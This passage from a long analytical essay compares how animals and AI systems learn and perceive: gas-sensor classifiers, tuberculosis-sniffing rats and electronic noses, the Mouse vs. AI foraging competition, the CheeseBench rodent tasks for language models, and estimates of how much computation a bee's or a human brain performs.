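The top two rows use the same sparse code, so the simple readout lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on single gases and almost 15 with mixtures. With the better readout, the fixed random connections did about as well as the best support-vector machine. So the readout's learning rule and coarse weights were the main limits on this system's accuracy, and the built-in wiring limited it very little. MothNet's fast version also stopped improving because of its readout, and its lack of information about neighbouring pixels probably limited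 its accuracy too.

The simple readout learned quickly. It scored 59.6% after one exposure to each of the three gases, where chance is 33%, and 80.1% after seven exposures to each. But each exposure lasted 20 seconds. In a related experiment, the sensors delivered about 19 readings during an exposure of that length, so "one example" again contained more than one view of the same thing.

An engineer with plenty of data can therefore keep the fly's wiring and train a better readout. *FLY-CL* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a fly-inspired method to the features of a nearly frozen pretrained network. This may suit images better than random connections from raw pixels, but most of the prior knowledge comes from pretraining.

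### The limits of the sensors

No learning rule can separate two odours that produce the same sensor signals. *Synthetic Biology meets Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) trained a network on signals from different sets of odour receptors and found that accuracy depended on the number of receptors and the chemical structure of the odours. In Juny Pina and colleagues' experiment, the two best methods both scored about 80% on mixtures, within a percentage point of each other. That could mean the sensors, or the way the gases arrived, had become the main obstacle.

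Cheap sensors are often slow and unselective. Juny Pina and colleagues used metal-oxide sensors, which each respond to many gases and take 20 to 40 seconds to do so. Accuracy was close to chance when a new gas was released, because the chamber still held the previous one, but it rose quickly, well before the sensors had settled. CSIRO's *E-Noses* (2009), from Australia's national science agency, describes a system for comparing sensors of this type directly with the receptors of the vinegar fly (fruit fly). Stephen Trowell of CSIRO said at the time that electronic noses were less discriminating than biological ones.

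### Rats and electronic noses on tuberculosis

A trained animal has both a nose and a brain that has learned which smells to report. African giant pouched rats, for example, can learn to detect tuberculosis by smelling sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. Trainers reward them for pausing over samples from infected people. The training takes months, so the rats are not learning from a few examples.

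Researchers usually report a medical test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it flags, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people it clears. Sensitivity is H in signal detection theory, and specificity is 1 − F. In 2012 Georgies Mgode and colleagues tested rats on sputum from 289 people. The rats flagged 45 of 56 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 63 of 228 people without it, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 72%. Fewer than half of the people they flagged in these two groups had the disease, so the rats could help doctors choose whom to test further but not make a diagnosis.

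Electronic noses usually test breath instead. In 2019 Antonia Saktiawati and colleagues reported that a hand-held device tested in Indonesia had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 42% among people with suspected tuberculosis. A review from the same year, also led by Saktiawati, pooled studies of electronic noses and found 93% for both measures.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
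| Rats, sputum | 80% | 72% | 1.45 |
| Hand-held electronic nose, breath | 78% | 42% | 0.57 |
| Electronic noses, pooled studies | 93% | 93% | 2.95 |

The rats look better or worse than electronic noses depending on which of these results one picks. Much of the difference between the results may come from the people tested. Tuberculosis patients are easier to tell from healthy volunteers than from patients who have a cough for some other reason, and a clinic needs to make the harder distinction. The studies also differ in the type of sample and in the standards used to decide who was infected.

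Even a fair comparison of an animal and an electronic nose on the same patients would not show whether the more accurate one had better sensors or better learning. To separate the two, researchers would have to record the responses of animal receptors and electronic sensors to the same samples, then feed both sets of recordings into the same learning program. They could then keep the recordings fixed and change the program, as Juny Pina and colleagues did with their gas recordings.

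## Coping with changed conditions and unknown rules: rodents and artificial agents

Fixed recordings make two learners easy to compare, but animals rarely get such steady data. A mouse that learns a route in clear air may have to follow it in fog, and nobody tells it beforehand what earns a reward. Tests with fixed sets of pictures mostly leave out both problems. The artificial chicks faced a version of the first problem, and failed, when the background behind their object changed. Researchers have now studied both problems in mice, rats and artificial agents, although they haven't always given animals and machines the same task.

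### A foraging game for mice and machines

In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) had mice and computer programs play the same video game. The player stands among trees, shrubs and swaying grass and has five seconds to reach a grey object that appears up to 30° to the left or right. The object is about as bright as its surroundings, so it doesn't stand out much. The researchers also ran the game as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

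The mouse runs on a styrofoam ball that floats on air, with its head fixed in place and three screens around it. Sensors track the ball, and its motion moves the mouse through the game. The mouse gets a drop of water if it reaches the object, and a short tone sounds if time runs out.

The programs are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. An agent receives a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels and chooses how to move and turn. It gains 20 points for reaching the object and loses one point for each action, so it does best by getting there quickly. The organisers supplied baseline agents that learned by proximal policy optimisation. This method makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how much its behaviour can change in one update.

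Mice and agents both started with the object close by, and the game moved it further away as they improved. Fourteen mice needed an average of 13 sessions to reach 70% success at the full distance. If these sessions were as long as those of expert mice (200 to 300 trials in about 20 minutes), each mouse took 2,600 to 3,900 trials on average, over a little more than four hours.

The researchers then changed how the scene looked. According to the training guide on the Mouse vs. AI competition site, the mice had until then trained only in the clear scene. Entrants could also train their agents in fog, but the organisers kept three other changes secret.

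Three expert mice served as the comparison. The organisers offered entrants the mice's success rates in each condition, but their paper describes the outcome only in words. The mice kept a high success rate under difficult conditions, whereas the baseline agents often failed. According to the competition's Mouse vs. AI home page, the mice showed "only a modest drop in success". The only figure given for the mice is that experts routinely exceeded 70% success.

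*Uncovering behavioral strategies* (Schneider, 2025), a conference abstract from the same project, describes an agent with a two-layer network. The agent and the mice both learned the game within a few hundred trials and ran and turned at similar speeds, but the mice coped significantly better with most of the visual changes. In the abstract, "learned" presumably refers to an easier standard than the 70% criterion at full distance, which took the mice ten times as many trials.

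### What the competition score measures

The organisers scored each agent in five conditions: the clear scene, fog and the three secret changes. The final score is

score = (average success rate + lowest success rate)/2

Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of trials in four conditions and 50% in the fifth. Its average success rate is 88.4%, its lowest is 50%, and its score is 69.2%. The score reflects the failure in the fifth condition much more than the plain average does.

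Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, describe the winning entry, which scored 95.4%, halfway between 96.8% and 94.0%. They treat 96.8% as the success rate in standard conditions and 94.0% as the rate under perturbation, but the organisers define the two numbers as the average and lowest success rates across five conditions. The paper's results fit the organisers' definition better. With 100 trials in each condition, the lowest rate must be a whole percentage and the average a multiple of 0.2, which is true of all the lowest rates they report and all but one of the averages. On this reading, the winner succeeded on 94% of trials in its worst condition and averaged 97.5% across the other four.

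### Why a small network won

Pham and colleagues expected a complicated network to do best and tried several before they settled on a simple one:

| Network | Average | Lowest | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 80.96% | 51% | 65.98% |
| 4 layers | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% |
| 4 layers, trained with altered pictures | 72.6% | 47% | 59.8% |
| 2 layers | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |
| 2 layers with gating | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% |
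| 2 layers with gating and normalisation | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% |

They report that the deep network lost 35% under perturbation. The table shows a fall from 80.96% to 51%, which is 30 percentage points, or 37% of the starting value. If 80.96% is the average over all five conditions, including the worst one, the other four averaged about 88%, and the network's loss in its worst condition was larger than 30 points.

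Pham and colleagues think the deep network had enough capacity to memorise details of the training scenes, while the small network had to rely on features that stay the same when the scene's appearance changes. Finding a grey object in a simple scene also may not need many stages of processing. But deep networks are harder to train by reinforcement learning, and some of the team's other designs never learned the game properly. The results therefore show that this deep network, trained in this way, was fragile, but not that depth makes agents fragile in general.

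More varied training didn't help either. The team altered the four-layer network's training pictures with rain, fog, darkness, colour changes and random masks, and its score fell by 28 points. They suspect the altered pictures looked too different from the real test conditions.

The winner adds gating and normalisation to the plain two-layer network. Gating multiplies each feature by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the network can turn down features that are unreliable in the current picture. Normalisation subtracts the average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by the spread. Pham and colleagues credit normalisation with cancelling changes in overall light, but it would not do so if the average and spread were fixed during training. If the training pictures have an average of 100 and a spread of 20, a pixel of 120 becomes +1. At half the light, the same pixel is 60, which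 becomes −2 under the training values. It becomes +1 again only if the average and spread are also halved, to 50 and 10.

The gain from normalisation could also be partly luck. The lowest success rate rose from 88 to 94 in 100 trials, and two equally good agents would fairly often differ by at least that much. The 38-point gap between the plain two-layer and 24-layer networks in their worst conditions is far too large to be luck.

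### Setting 95.4% beside the mice

The winner succeeded much more often than the 70% that qualified a mouse as an expert, so it probably outscored the mice. A higher score alone doesn't show that it was more robust, because the mice's scores may understate their competence. Schneider and colleagues ended a session only once the mice had drunk enough and their running had declined, so the mice probably failed some trials because they were no longer thirsty, not because they had trouble seeing.

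The agents also had some advantages over the mice. Fog was new to the mice but not necessarily to the agents. The agents' images were about 2.4 times as sharp as a mouse's vision, although they covered a narrower view. Because the three other changes were secret, the scores in the table presumably came from the organisers' tests. If so, Pham and colleagues could choose among their designs by how well each coped with changes it had never trained on.

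The mice needed less practice than the winning agent, which Pham and colleagues trained for 1.75 million steps in two phases. They report that the total reward of one unsuccessful agent fell to about −50 per trial, which suggests about 50 actions in a full five-second trial. At that rate, the winner had at least 35,000 trials, roughly ten times as many as a mouse needed to become an expert. But the agent started with random weights, while the mice already had months of experience of seeing and running.

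Success rates also don't measure how an animal moves. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares mice and agents in an arena and finds that mice keep close to the walls even after they have mastered the task, probably because of an innate tendency. Trained agents use the centre more, where the routes to the goal are more efficient. Following walls may keep a mouse alive in the wild, but it would lower its score in a five-second race to a target.

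The competition therefore weakens the common claim that artificial agents can't cope with visual changes they haven't trained on. The baseline agents often failed, but entrants had only from July to November 2025 to improve on them, and a network with 1.4 million adjustable numbers did so. That network plays one game with one kind of target, and nobody has shown that it would recognise a different target or a real one.

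### Predicting activity in the mouse's brain

Schneider and colleagues also recorded from the visual cortex of the mice during play and used the recordings for a second contest. The organisers showed each agent the scenes the mice had seen, then tested how well a linear model could predict each neuron's activity from the agent's internal features. Entrants could not train their agents on the recordings. The organisers released short samples covering 19,746 neurons and withheld recordings from more than 50,000 neurons for the official test.

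The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 0 means no relation and 1 means predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity. Pham and colleagues won this contest too, using a different network with 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million adjustable parameters. It scored 0.1517, while a two-layer network like their robust one scored 0.1451.

They conclude that the visual cortex has rich, layered representations that only a large network can approximate. The evidence for this is thin. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and both networks account for about that much. Copies of the deep network saved at different points in its training had correlations between 0.1467 and 0.1517, a spread almost as large as its lead over the small one. Probably no network could predict all of the remaining 98%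 from the scene, because neurons in the visual cortex also respond to running and attention.

The contest suggests that playing well and resembling a mouse's brain don't necessarily go together. The mouse uses its visual cortex for much more than finding a grey object, so there is no reason to expect a network trained only on this game to develop the same features.

### Finding out what the task is

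In the foraging game, mice first learned that a sound meant water, and agents got a reward their designers had chosen for one known task. Discovering what to do is harder when the task is unknown. The Animal-AI Testbed, which Matthew Crosby and colleagues described in 2020, was an early attempt to measure how well agents can do this. Its agents moved through a simulated three-dimensional world and faced problems psychologists had developed for animals.

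GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* lists ten problem categories, including obstacles, spatial reasoning, numbers and object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight). Entrants received only the category names and short descriptions. They could try their agents on 300 representative problems, but the only feedback was a score for each category. This made it difficult to build an agent around particular test items, although entrants still knew which abilities would be tested.

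### Nine rodent experiments drawn as text

The testbed did not copy particular rodent experiments, so its scores are hard to compare with published results from animals. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) instead converts nine standard experiments on mice and rats into maps made of text characters and gives them to large language models. Five are mazes. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a round pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and has to remember the platform's location. The radial arm maze has eight arms, four of them with food, and the animal should collect all the food without entering an arm twice. The other four experiments test whether an animal learns to press a lever, leave a compartment when a signal warns of something unpleasant, prefer the place where it found a reward, or remember a sample and choose the other option.

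A model moves by writing words such as "forward" or "rotate left", up to eight at a time. It receives the last five maps and moves, and can write itself a note of up to 500 characters. Every task begins with the same prompt, which doesn't mention the task's goal but includes instructions to maximise reward, repeat what earns reward, keep track of position and test hypotheses. The version on the software's download page, PyPI's *CheeseBench*, also defines the symbols for walls and for the model's position.

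Agents that moved at random succeeded on 38.0% of trials, so luck alone is enough for a good part of the score. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best of all was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7:

| | Average over nine tasks | Radial arm maze |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 90% |
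| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% | 70% |

Two larger Qwen models scored no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The two Claude models succeeded under the same conditions, which shows that the limit Bugaud had first suspected, an inability to keep track of which arms had been visited, doesn't apply to language models in general.

The shuttle box, the task with the warning signal, gave the opposite result. One open-weight model scored 95%, but most of the seven proprietary models scored between 10% and 40%. The rodent reference was 70%. Bugaud suggests the stronger models may be too cautious to act early. A simple reinforcement-learning program, which stores the value of each action in a table, scored 100% on this task and 0% on the spatial mazes.

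### Does 86.7% match a rodent?

Opus 4.7's average corresponds to 78 successes in 90 trials, and the rodent reference to 71. This seven-trial lead would be modest even if both numbers came from a straightforward test, because sampling error alone gives the model's score a range of roughly 78% to 92%.

The scoring method makes the lead weaker still. Each model played every task in three views: a map from above, a cropped map around the player and a rough three-dimensional drawing. Each proprietary model normally had ten trials per task and view, and only its best view on each task counted. Picking the best of three short runs favours lucky ones. If a model's true success rate were 80% in every task and view, its best view would average 90% by chance. The bias is smaller for tasks that a model always solves or always fails, but Bugaud says counting only the map from above lowers scores by about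 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent reference.

No rodent did these tasks in this form. Bugaud used published learning curves, which measure such things as path length or number of errors, to estimate the share of trials that would count as successes at the end of training, and describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points. The shuttle box figure of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill; inactive rats reached about 53%. The download page gives the same nine percentages as the paper but cites different source articles for five of them, so the values can't be tied closely to particular experiments.

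Some tasks also lost their main difficulty when they became text. A real mouse can't see the platform in the water maze, but the text map marks it with a symbol. A program that looks for the symbol and takes the shortest path to it succeeds every time, without remembering where the platform is. The text version of the star maze also marks its hidden goal. The text version of the radial arm maze has no explicit penalty for entering an arm twice, while the rodents' 70% counts only trials without such errors. If revisits don't cause a model to fail, it could succeed partly through persistence.

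The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments. The water maze and the radial arm maze appear in a huge number of articles, so a model that recognises an eight-armed layout may be relying on their descriptions of the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the open-weight models were presumably trained on much of the same literature and hardly ever solved the radial maze. Mazes with invented layouts and rules would show whether a model recognises the task or discovers its rules. Scores for each trial would also help, since a model that succeeds on its first attempt didn't learn the goal from reward.

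Other differences favour the rodents. Their values come from the end of several training sessions, whereas a model's score includes its first attempts. The text interface may also hold the models back. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B saw only one past observation instead of ten, its score rose from 26.7% to 57.0%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.7% to 31.9%. Noise explains some of this, because four runs with apparently identical settings gave scores from 31.1% to 46.7%. Bugaud therefore treats the results as describing a model together with its interface.

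On this evidence, the strongest models can work out and solve most of these simplified tasks from text and reward, but weaker models can't. Nobody has tested the animals and the models on the same tasks, so we don't know whether the strongest models do as well as a mouse or rat.

CheeseBench also provides little evidence about perception. When Bugaud replaced the text with pictures, the scores of the two best-performing open-weight models dropped from 68.0% to 43.0% and from 64.7% to 50.2%. Bugaud blames the pictures, which were small and noisy, and gives no picture results for the proprietary models.

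### Mazes without a map

A test can avoid several of these problems by measuring animals directly and giving the machine no map. An earlier study had recorded ten mice in a maze of branching corridors in complete darkness. For *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual copy of this maze and used it to test 17 people, who could see only one and a half tiles ahead, and two artificial agents. Neither the mice nor the people had any training in mazes or knew where the reward was.

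In an hour, mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and people 16.4. In both species, about 30% of individuals showed a sudden insight, after which they moved through the maze much more efficiently. Some people did worse because they remembered a trick for solving mazes, following one wall.

The artificial agents could detect only what was directly in front of, behind and beside them. One was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action, and the other was OpenAI's language model o1-mini. Neither collected any rewards. Guimarães and colleagues then added the agent's position and direction to its input, to imitate an animal's sense of how far it has walked and turned. With this information, the Q-network learned the best path after 100,000 steps, whereas a person moving nonstop at the game's speed of 1.5 tiles a second would cover only 5,400 tiles in the hour.

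The Q-network's first failure was due more to its limited input than to an inability to learn. Many junctions in the maze look identical from close up, so a network that responds only to its current surroundings has to treat them alike. The mice could remember how they had reached each junction. Guimarães and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms could solve the maze easily if they had built-in knowledge of how such grids work.

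The language model did have a record of its earlier moves, but even with coordinates it collected only a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than the average mouse or person in a similar time. The run had to stop there because the record had become too long, after about seven hours and at a cost of $15. A person can walk 600 tiles in less than seven minutes. The result also applies only to o1-mini, which was far weaker than the models that later solved the radial maze in text. Running those models in this maze, with the same narrow view, would test much better whether they can match a mouse.

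The mice in the dark maze may have relied heavily on their sense of movement. *PacMouse* removes that cue. A mouse makes every decision at the same physical four-armed junction, and entering an arm moves it to another point in a hidden network of connections. Because the mouse keeps returning to the same place, it cannot use landmarks or a sense of distance to work out where it is in the network. Mice still often did better than a range of simple artificial strategies. Researchers can run any learning program on the same network, so they could also use the task to measure how many choices a stronger agent needs to match the mice.

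## How much computation an animal's perception is worth

Counting how many choices a learner needs leaves out how much computation goes into each choice. For a program, researchers can count the multiplications. For an animal, they have to estimate how many computer operations its nervous tissue is equivalent to. One way is to pick a task that both tissue and programs do, such as finding edges in a picture, and count the operations a program needs for it. Another is to estimate how many operations it would take to imitate each part of the tissue.

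### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with a job. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its function is fairly well understood and robot vision programs do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes its output as about a million signals, one for each fibre of the optic nerve. Each signal reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so

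1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec writes this as 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10^14 instructions per second. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) applies the same scaling to a rat brain, assumed to weigh one gram, and gets about 50,000 MIPS. Moravec calls this a "risky extrapolation" that has to be used until there is something better.

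Moravec's scaling by volume assumes that a cubic millimetre of any brain tissue does as much useful computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neuron count instead would give 1 million MIPS for the human brain, a hundredth of his figure. One reason to prefer volume is that retinal neurons are small and most have fairly few connections, but a lot of the brain's volume is wiring that only carries signals from place to place.

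The retina's 1,000 MIPS is also uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) lists attempts to predict the signals of individual retinal cells. One simple model's predictions correlated 80% with a cell's real response to a film, while the cell's responses to repeated showings correlated 85% to 90% with each other. But the most demanding models in the list, including two of retinal cells, need between 10 million and 10 billion FLOP/s per cell. Even at 10 million, modelling a million output cells would take 10,000 times Moravec's figure, unless the models shared calculations. These models are meant to reproduce the cells' signals closely, whereas Moravec's figure is for a program that only does the same kind of job.

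*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) uses chess to check the estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as easy to believe, so the comparison provides little support for the estimate.

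### From synapses and neurons

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He considered several methods and gave most weight to one that starts from the brain's parts. Its main formula is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

The first part of the formula covers the effect of spikes, which are neurons' electrical pulses, arriving at synapses, and the second covers each neuron's "decision" whether to fire a spike of its own. For the human brain, Carlsmith uses these values:

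| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Each part of the formula comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives the same range for the whole brain. The low value of 1 FLOP per spike is enough for a single addition, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. The high value could also cover more complicated effects. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning.

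He assumes a low spike rate partly because spikes use a lot of energy. According to one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The computation needed per neuron depends on how closely a program has to imitate the neuron. A simple unit like those in artificial networks, updated 100 times a second, needs about 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million FLOP/s.

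The result is an amount of computation that would probably be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, but it is not the minimum needed. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is required. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 falls within Carlsmith's main range, but that range is so wide that the agreement only weakly supports Moravec's estimate.

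Counting parts can greatly overestimate what a system computes. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 the chip actually performs. Estimates for brains could be too high for a similar reason, since many neurons often carry the same information. But the method could also underestimate, because it counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that had to update every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a human brain, even at one FLOP per update.

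### The honeybee's 20 billion FLOP

Guicost applied Carlsmith's method to the honeybee, using a million neurons and a billion synapses. At 0.3 spikes per second per synapse and 10 FLOP per spike, the synapses need 3 billion FLOP/s. At 10,000 FLOP/s each, the neurons need another 10 billion, for a total of 13 billion FLOP/s.

Not all of this goes into choosing a picture. Guicost counted only the mushroom bodies, which contain about a third of the bee's neurons, and assumed that a choice takes five seconds. A third of 13 billion for five seconds is about 22 billion FLOP, which guicost rounds to 20 billion. The next table shows what happens when one input moves within its bounds and the others keep their central values:

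| Input | Central value | Bounds | FLOP per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 | 18 to 33 billion |
| FLOP per spike | 10 | 1 to 100 | 17 to 67 billion |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 10,000 | 100 to 1,000,000 | 5 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| All three of these together | | | 0.3 billion to 1.8 trillion |
| Share of the brain used | One third | Up to all of it | Up to 65 billion |
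| Seconds per choice | 5 | Up to 30 | Up to 130 billion |

The computation needed per neuron affects the total far more than the other inputs do. The number of synapses is poorly known, but it has little effect at the central values. If bees had only as many synapses per neuron as fruit flies, and 810,000 neurons instead of a million, the total would fall from 13 billion FLOP/s to about 9 billion.

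The 30-second limit comes from the Canberra experiment, where about ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes. The five-second figure is, as guicost says, somewhat arbitrary. In MaBouDi and colleagues' experiment, confident bees landed on artificial flowers after an average of 0.6 seconds, and a choice that quick would take only 2.6 billion FLOP.

Counting only the mushroom bodies is also questionable, because it leaves out the optic lobes, which have about half of the bee's neurons. Including both raises the estimate to about 56 billion FLOP per choice. Finally, guicost assumed that bee neurons fire as often as human ones and take as much computation to imitate. Small animals can often see faster changes than large ones can, so their synapses may be more active.

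Moravec's method gives a lower figure. His scaling by volume works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each human neuron, and he applied this rate to a housefly's 100,000 neurons to get 100 million instructions per second. A bee's million neurons would come to 1 billion. Using guicost's one third and five seconds, a choice would take about 1.7 billion instructions. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

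### A direct count for the network

Guicost compared the bee's 20 billion FLOP with 20 million for the network, and concluded that the bee used about 1,000 times as much computation. The bee's figure is very uncertain. The network's figure could be made more certain, since Guicost estimated it by scaling down a published figure for a different network, ResNet-18, to account for depth and picture size. Guicost noted that a count from the network's own design would probably be more accurate.

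Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, describe that design in enough detail to make the count, although neither they nor guicost published one. The network has four blocks with three layers each. Every layer in a block applies the same number of filters, which are small feature detectors that look at 3 × 3 positions at a time. After each block, the network halves the width and height of its picture. The number of multiplications in a layer is

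positions in the picture × 9 × inputs at each position × filters

The second layer of the first block, for example, has 32 × 32 positions, 64 inputs and 64 filters, so it needs 1,024 × 9 × 64 × 64, or about 38 million multiplications. The same calculation for all twelve layers gives:

| Block | Picture size | Filters | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 million |
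| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 million |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 million |
| Total | | | 514 million |

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network needs about 1.03 billion FLOP per picture, roughly 50 times guicost's figure. The bee-to-network ratio therefore falls from about 1,000 to about 20. Shortcut connections around the blocks would add about 2% to the network's FLOP count.

Most of the difference comes from the size at which the two networks first process the picture. ResNet-18 reduces the picture to a quarter of its width and height before its main layers, whereas Lee and colleagues' network runs its first block at full size, with 16 times as many positions. The published operation count for ResNet-18 also appears to treat a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which accounts for another factor of two. Most of the remaining difference comes from wider layers.

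The ratio of 20 covers only the new picture, but the network also has to process the labelled examples. With four options, as in the bees' task, it processes five pictures at a cost of about 5.1 billion FLOP, and the ratio falls to about 4. Fitting the boundaries between the categories adds very little arithmetic. With five examples and five categories, the solver adjusts only 25 numbers. (It does take time. Lee and colleagues measured 78 milliseconds per task, compared with 60 for a simpler rule, though on larger pictures and with many pictures to classify.)

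Including the examples seems fairer to the bee, which had to look at a sample and four options on every visit. But a network that classifies many pictures from the same categories can process the examples once and store the result, so the 20 is the better figure for that use.

### The choice of network

The network that guicost chose was considerably more accurate than the bees, whose score corresponds to about 55% with five options. Lee and colleagues reported a closer match to the bees from Prototypical Networks with a small feature stage, which scored 55.5% on the same pictures.

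This smaller network has about 64 filters per layer, and the standard version has four layers and halves the picture after each one. By the same method of counting, it needs about 28 million FLOP per picture. Setting the bee's 20 billion against both networks gives:

| Network | Score with five options | FLOP per picture | Bee-to-network ratio, new picture only | Ratio with the examples included |
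|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' network | 72.8% | 1.03 billion | 20 | 4 |
| Small Prototypical Network | 55.5% | 28 million | 700 | 140 |

At roughly equal accuracy, guicost's ratio of 1,000 is about right, although its calculation was wrong for the network it described. The larger network uses 36 times as much computation to gain 17 percentage points of accuracy.

The small network is the right comparison unless poor resolution or wandering attention lowered the bees' scores, in which case the larger network may be a closer match. A commenter on guicost's post pointed out that engineers can cut a network's computation at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, for example by using less precise numbers or dropping connections whose weights are near zero. Both networks could therefore perform about as well with less computation.

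Most of the uncertainty in the comparison still comes from the estimate for the bee. With all three inputs from Carlsmith set to their bounds, the bee uses between a third as much computation as Lee and colleagues' network and about 1,800 times as much. Compared with the small network, the bee uses 12 to 65,000 times as much.

### A bee does more than sort pictures

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the comparison sets a program trained for one task against an animal that evolved to do many. Bees presumably use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, while the network needs only features that help with classification. Shah also expected bees to be more general at classification itself, because the network would probably fail on very different pictures, such as stylised ones, and bees presumably wouldn't. Another commenter added that if bees had needed only this skill to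 survive, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons.

Guicost agreed that this was probably the largest bias against the bee and saw no clear way to correct for it. One option is to count only part of the tissue's computation toward the task. Carlsmith, whom guicost cites, supposed that image classification uses between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex. Guicost suggested the same shares as guesses for the bee's mushroom bodies. A choice would then take between 60 million and 2 billion FLOP. Lee and colleagues' network uses more than the low figure and about half the high one, so it would no longer be clear whether the network or the bee uses less computation. The small network would still use 2 to 70 times less than the bee.

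These shares are guesses about a different animal and a different part of the brain. MaBouDi and colleagues' simulated bee, which learned simple patterns with a few dozen cells between its eye and its learning centre, makes a small share plausible. However, the rest of a real bee's brain keeps working while it looks at a picture. A small share of the brain's computation is the right measure for the skill alone, but the whole brain should be counted for an animal that can learn this skill among many others.

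Guicost also used the ratio to estimate how much less computation than a human brain a very capable AI system might need. Shah thought such a system would need much more breadth than an image classifier, so he guessed that the ratio should be divided by about 50, which reduced it from 1,000 to 20. Dividing the recalculated ratio of 20 by 50 gives 0.4, which means the system would need about 2.5 times as much computation as the brain. This affects any forecast built on guicost's original ratio.

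Another commenter suggested combining many learning programs into a virtual bee and seeing how much of a bee's behaviour it could reproduce. This would avoid dividing up the bee's brain, since the comparison would cover everything the bee does. But it would be much harder, because the virtual bee would have to fly, navigate and find food as well as classify pictures.

### Adding the cost of training

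The comparison so far leaves out training, as a reader of guicost's post objected. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a larger image classifier, which needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

Lee and colleagues' paper gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the computation used to train their network. The version that scored 72.8% trained for 21 rounds of 1,000 practice tasks. Each task had five categories, with five labelled pictures and six test pictures per category, which makes 55 pictures per task and about 1.2 million in all, including repeats. Training on a picture typically takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, which brings the total to about 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether each round contained 1,000 tasks or 1,000 batches of eight tasks, and if it was batches,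 the total is eight times as large.

Whether this cancels the network's advantage depends on how much the network is used. It needs 1 billion FLOP per picture, compared with the bee's 20 billion, so it would make up for the lower training figure after about 190,000 pictures and the higher one after 1.5 million. A trained network can also be copied, which spreads the training computation over more machines. As Moravec points out, animals have to learn individually, whereas one machine can pass on what it has learned to others.

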